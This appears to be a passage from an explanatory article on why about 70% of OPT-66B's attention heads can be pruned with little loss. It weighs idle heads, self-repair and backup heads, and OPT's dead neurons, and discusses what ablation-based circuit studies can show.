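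To test this explanation, researchers could remove one fixed set of heads from OPT-66B and measure the trimmed model's perplexity on news, code and conversation, its recall of training text and its translations. If it did much worse than the original on these while keeping its scores on the 14 tasks, the choice of tasks would explain much of why so many heads could be removed. If the removed heads had never learned anything useful, the trimmed model should do about as well as the original on all of these measures.

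### Heads that write almost nothing

Heads with nothing relevant to attend to often put their attention on the first token, and may then add almost nothing to the running representation. Removing them should not hurt performance on any measure. Ranked removal would find such heads easily, because the gradient score multiplies the gradient by the head's output, and that output would be close to zero.

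Idle heads are common, but they make up far less than 70% of the heads measured in newer models. Heads that attend mostly to the first token are not always idle, since removing a quarter of Llama-3.1-8B's heads on that basis nearly tripled its perplexity. Sok and colleagues found that the same cut did less harm in Gemma-3-12B, where perplexity rose from 10.2 to 13.6 and average multiple-choice accuracy fell from 71.6% to 69.4%. Some of the damage may come from removing heads whose output is constant but not zero.

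"Idle" also has no single definition. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set each of their 12 scores to select about 10% of Llama-3.1-8B's heads, and even the two most similar selections shared just 58% of the heads that appeared in either. They also describe an experiment by Guo and colleagues on Llama 2 7B, in which the effect of zeroing a head could depend on whether the text came from Wikipedia or GitHub. A head that is idle on all 14 tasks might therefore be active on code, and then both this explanation and the one about narrow tests would apply.

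The simplest check would be to measure the output sizes of the 3,225 heads that Bansal and colleagues removed from OPT-66B for each task. If most of these heads have outputs far smaller than their layer's average, idleness explains most of the result. If many have outputs as large as those of the remaining heads, removing them must have been harmless for another reason. Researchers could also train models with a constant added to the softmax denominator, a 2023 proposal by Miller that Sok and colleagues describe. This would let all of a head's weights approach zero, so idle heads would no longer need to put weight on the first token, and researchers could count them directly.

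### Other components compensate

Removing a head can change what later parts of the model do, and the change can hide some of the damage. Interpretability researchers call this self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for individual heads on ordinary text, mostly in Pythia and GPT-2 models. They started with a head's direct effect, which is how much its output adds to the score (the logit) of the correct next token, ignoring any influence through later components. They replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text and calculated

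self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 directly and its removal lowers the logit by only 0.2, then self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied a lot from token to token. Sometimes the logit even rose after the removal. Part of the effect came from the final Norm step, which divides the representation by its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the representation smaller, so Norm divides by less and everything that remains counts for more:

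change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

Here S is the divisor before the removal and S′ the divisor after it. For example, if the logit were 15 and the ratio 1.02, the first term would add 0.3, reducing a loss of 0.51 to 0.21. Rushing and Nanda estimate that Norm makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this figure as rough.

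However, Norm probably doesn't explain OPT-66B's stable accuracy. At a given position, the final Norm scales all the logits by the same factor, so it can't change which of two one-word answers scores higher.

Some neurons in later feed-forward blocks could also protect accuracy, because they partly cancel what earlier heads write. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. In Llama-7B, the most responsive neuron offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined.

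Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, studied heads that compensate when others are removed. Their main example is GPT-2 Small, a model with 144 heads, completing "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three heads do much of the copying of "Mary" to the output. The margin between the right name and the wrong one was originally 2.57, and removing all three heads changed it by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the three heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

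In Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, the authors argue that nothing takes over. They think the apparent backups were already pushing against the removed component's signal and that the removal only releases this pressure. They tested the idea on true/false statements in Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Instead of deleting the neurons that carried most of the verdict, they turned the neurons' signal down in steps and measured how much each later component r contributed to the right answer:

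contribution of r = own + γ · λ

λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when the neurons carry the signal for the opposite answer. A negative γ means the component contributes more as the signal weakens. A backup that switched on only after a failure would give a flat line followed by a jump. Ahmad and colleagues found roughly straight lines, with a γ reliably different from zero, for 68 of the 81 components they tested. Of these 68, 52 had a negative γ. They had chosen the components for their links to words about truth and falsity, so the proportion may not be typical.

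They also tested GPT-2 Small on the name task. Seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed the straight-line rule, and all seven had a negative γ. This fits a finding in *Copy Suppression* (2023), which attributes 39% of the self-repair on this task to two heads that lower the scores of names already in the text. It also makes "backup" a misleading term for at least some heads. But the paper's main experiments cover only one task and one answer token, so they don't rule out real backups elsewhere.

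The difference matters for the OPT-66B ranking. The gradient of the loss with respect to a head's output accounts for how everything downstream responds, at least to small changes. If a later neuron always cancels 70% of what a head writes, the gradient score reflects this, and the head correctly ranks low because removing it would do little harm. A backup that only starts working after the head is gone doesn't appear in the gradient, so pruning by a fixed ranking can remove both the head and its backup.

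Compensation can therefore explain why OPT-66B still performed well without 3,225 heads only if enough of the compensating components, which could be among the 1,383 remaining heads or in the feed-forward blocks, stayed in the model. To test this, researchers could remove the 3,225 heads while holding the outputs of all the remaining components at their original values. If the model did much worse than in the original experiment, the remaining components had been compensating. If it did just as well, the removed heads had contributed little directly, and compensation would not be the reason.

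### Peculiarities of OPT

OPT may have an unusually large number of parts that do little. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) studied the feed-forward neurons of the OPT models. It is easy to tell whether these neurons are active because their activation function, ReLU, sets negative numbers to zero. In some layers of OPT-66B, more than 70% of the neurons never activated on over 20 million tokens of text, including code, legal documents and Reddit posts. Nearly all of these "dead" neurons were in the first half of the network, and larger OPT models had more of them.

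This matches the OPT-66B result for feed-forward blocks quite closely. Bansal and colleagues found that removing any single block from the first 30 of 64 layers rarely hurt accuracy with zero or one solved example. If most of a block's neurons are dead, removing it does less damage. But a layer with 70% dead neurons still has about 11,000 live ones, and some of these have clear functions. Voita and colleagues found 5,351 neurons in OPT-66B that respond only to one or a few tokens, such as variants of "weather". Different layers mostly cover different tokens. No layer covers more than about 1,500, but together they cover over 10,000. A model could plausibly lose one feed-forward block with little effect on a benchmark but do worse after losing a dozen.

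Dead neurons don't fully explain why the early blocks were expendable. With five solved examples in the prompt, both early and late blocks seemed to matter for most tasks. Adding examples presumably doesn't change which neurons are dead, so the live ones must matter more in longer prompts. Voita and colleagues also note that a "dead" neuron may respond to something too rare to have occurred in the text they used.

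More importantly, dead neurons aren't direct evidence about heads. OPT would be a special case only if its design or training left more heads spare than in other model families. One possible cause is dropout, which randomly zeroes some of the numbers inside a model during training. Zhang and colleagues used a dropout rate of 0.1, which may have trained OPT to work with parts missing. Another possible cause is the series of emergency changes they made when training became unstable, but they describe these for OPT-175B, so it's unclear whether the changes affected OPT-66B.

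OPT's peculiarities can't be the only reason, because Llama-3.1-70B also has many heads that can be removed. The share of removable heads could still be unusually large in OPT. Repeating the OPT-66B experiment on a model of similar size from another family would test this. If close to 70% of that model's heads could be removed, OPT's peculiarities wouldn't be needed to explain the result. A much lower share would be harder to interpret, because undertraining could also explain the difference.

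### Which explanations can hold together

Undertraining and OPT's peculiarities would explain how the model came to have spare heads. The other three explanations describe what those heads do in the finished model, so any of them could be true alongside either of the first two. Too little training, for instance, could leave heads idle. Larger OPT models had less text per parameter and more dead neurons, which is consistent with undertraining, but Voita and colleagues suggest that a larger model may instead have more dead neurons because it has enough neurons to reserve some for rare patterns.

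Some of the 3,225 heads could be idle, some could matter only for other tasks, and others could have backups. An idle head can't also be compensated for on the same input, because removing it leaves nothing to compensate for. The table shows the results each explanation predicts for a single head.

| Measurement | Idle head | Head needed only for other tasks | Head that other components compensate for |
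|---|---|---|---|
| Size of its output on the 14 tasks | close to zero | any size | clearly above zero |
| Removal with later components held fixed | harmless | harmless | harmful |
| Removal on the 14 tasks together with its backups | harmless | harmless | harmful |
| Removal on other tasks | harmless if idle there too | harmful | probably harmless |

The first two rows would take a few evaluation runs if researchers removed heads in groups. The third is harder because they would first have to find the backups. Gong and colleagues do this by measuring how much more each remaining head matters after the original heads are removed. On the name task, their ranking scored 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the ranking scored about 0.40, so the backups seem to be specific to the heads they replace.

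### Why a removable head may still be useful

If removing a head does no harm, the model can do that task without it while the remaining parts are in place, but the head may still contribute when it is present. In GPT-2 Small, the three heads that copy "Mary" look nearly removable, but they help produce the answer whenever the model is intact.

Interpretability researchers often remove components from a model to find a circuit, a set of components that together produce a behaviour. If the model still performs a task with everything outside the set switched off, the set is sufficient for that task, on those inputs and with that way of switching components off. The test does not show that the intact model relies on that set alone, or that no other set would work. The OPT-66B experiment is therefore good evidence that the 1,383 remaining heads are a sufficient set, but Bansal and colleagues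 make a stronger claim when they call the important components a "core nucleus".

A head with a low importance score isn't necessarily useless either. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant head on any score computed for each head separately in the intact model, including gradient scores like the one used for OPT-66B. The backups in GPT-2 Small were hard but not impossible to detect, since the best such score reached 0.665 on the same scale.

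Rushing and Nanda are less worried about circuit studies. They argue that these studies only need to separate important components from unimportant ones, and that a few components matter so much more than the rest that partial self-repair rarely changes the result. Self-repair can still cause borderline components to be misclassified. They recommend either avoiding zero ablation, which changes the size of the representation most, or holding the normalization layer's divisor fixed during the removal.

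Their argument works best when a head has a large effect and self-repair hides only part of it. It works less well for backup heads, which may show almost no effect until something else fails. When Gong and colleagues added the heads they had found to the GPT-2 Small circuit, their measure of how much the circuit was missing fell from 0.47 to 0.24. Before calling a head irrelevant, a researcher should therefore also remove it together with the heads it might replace, and check whether the combined damage exceeds the sum of the separate effects.
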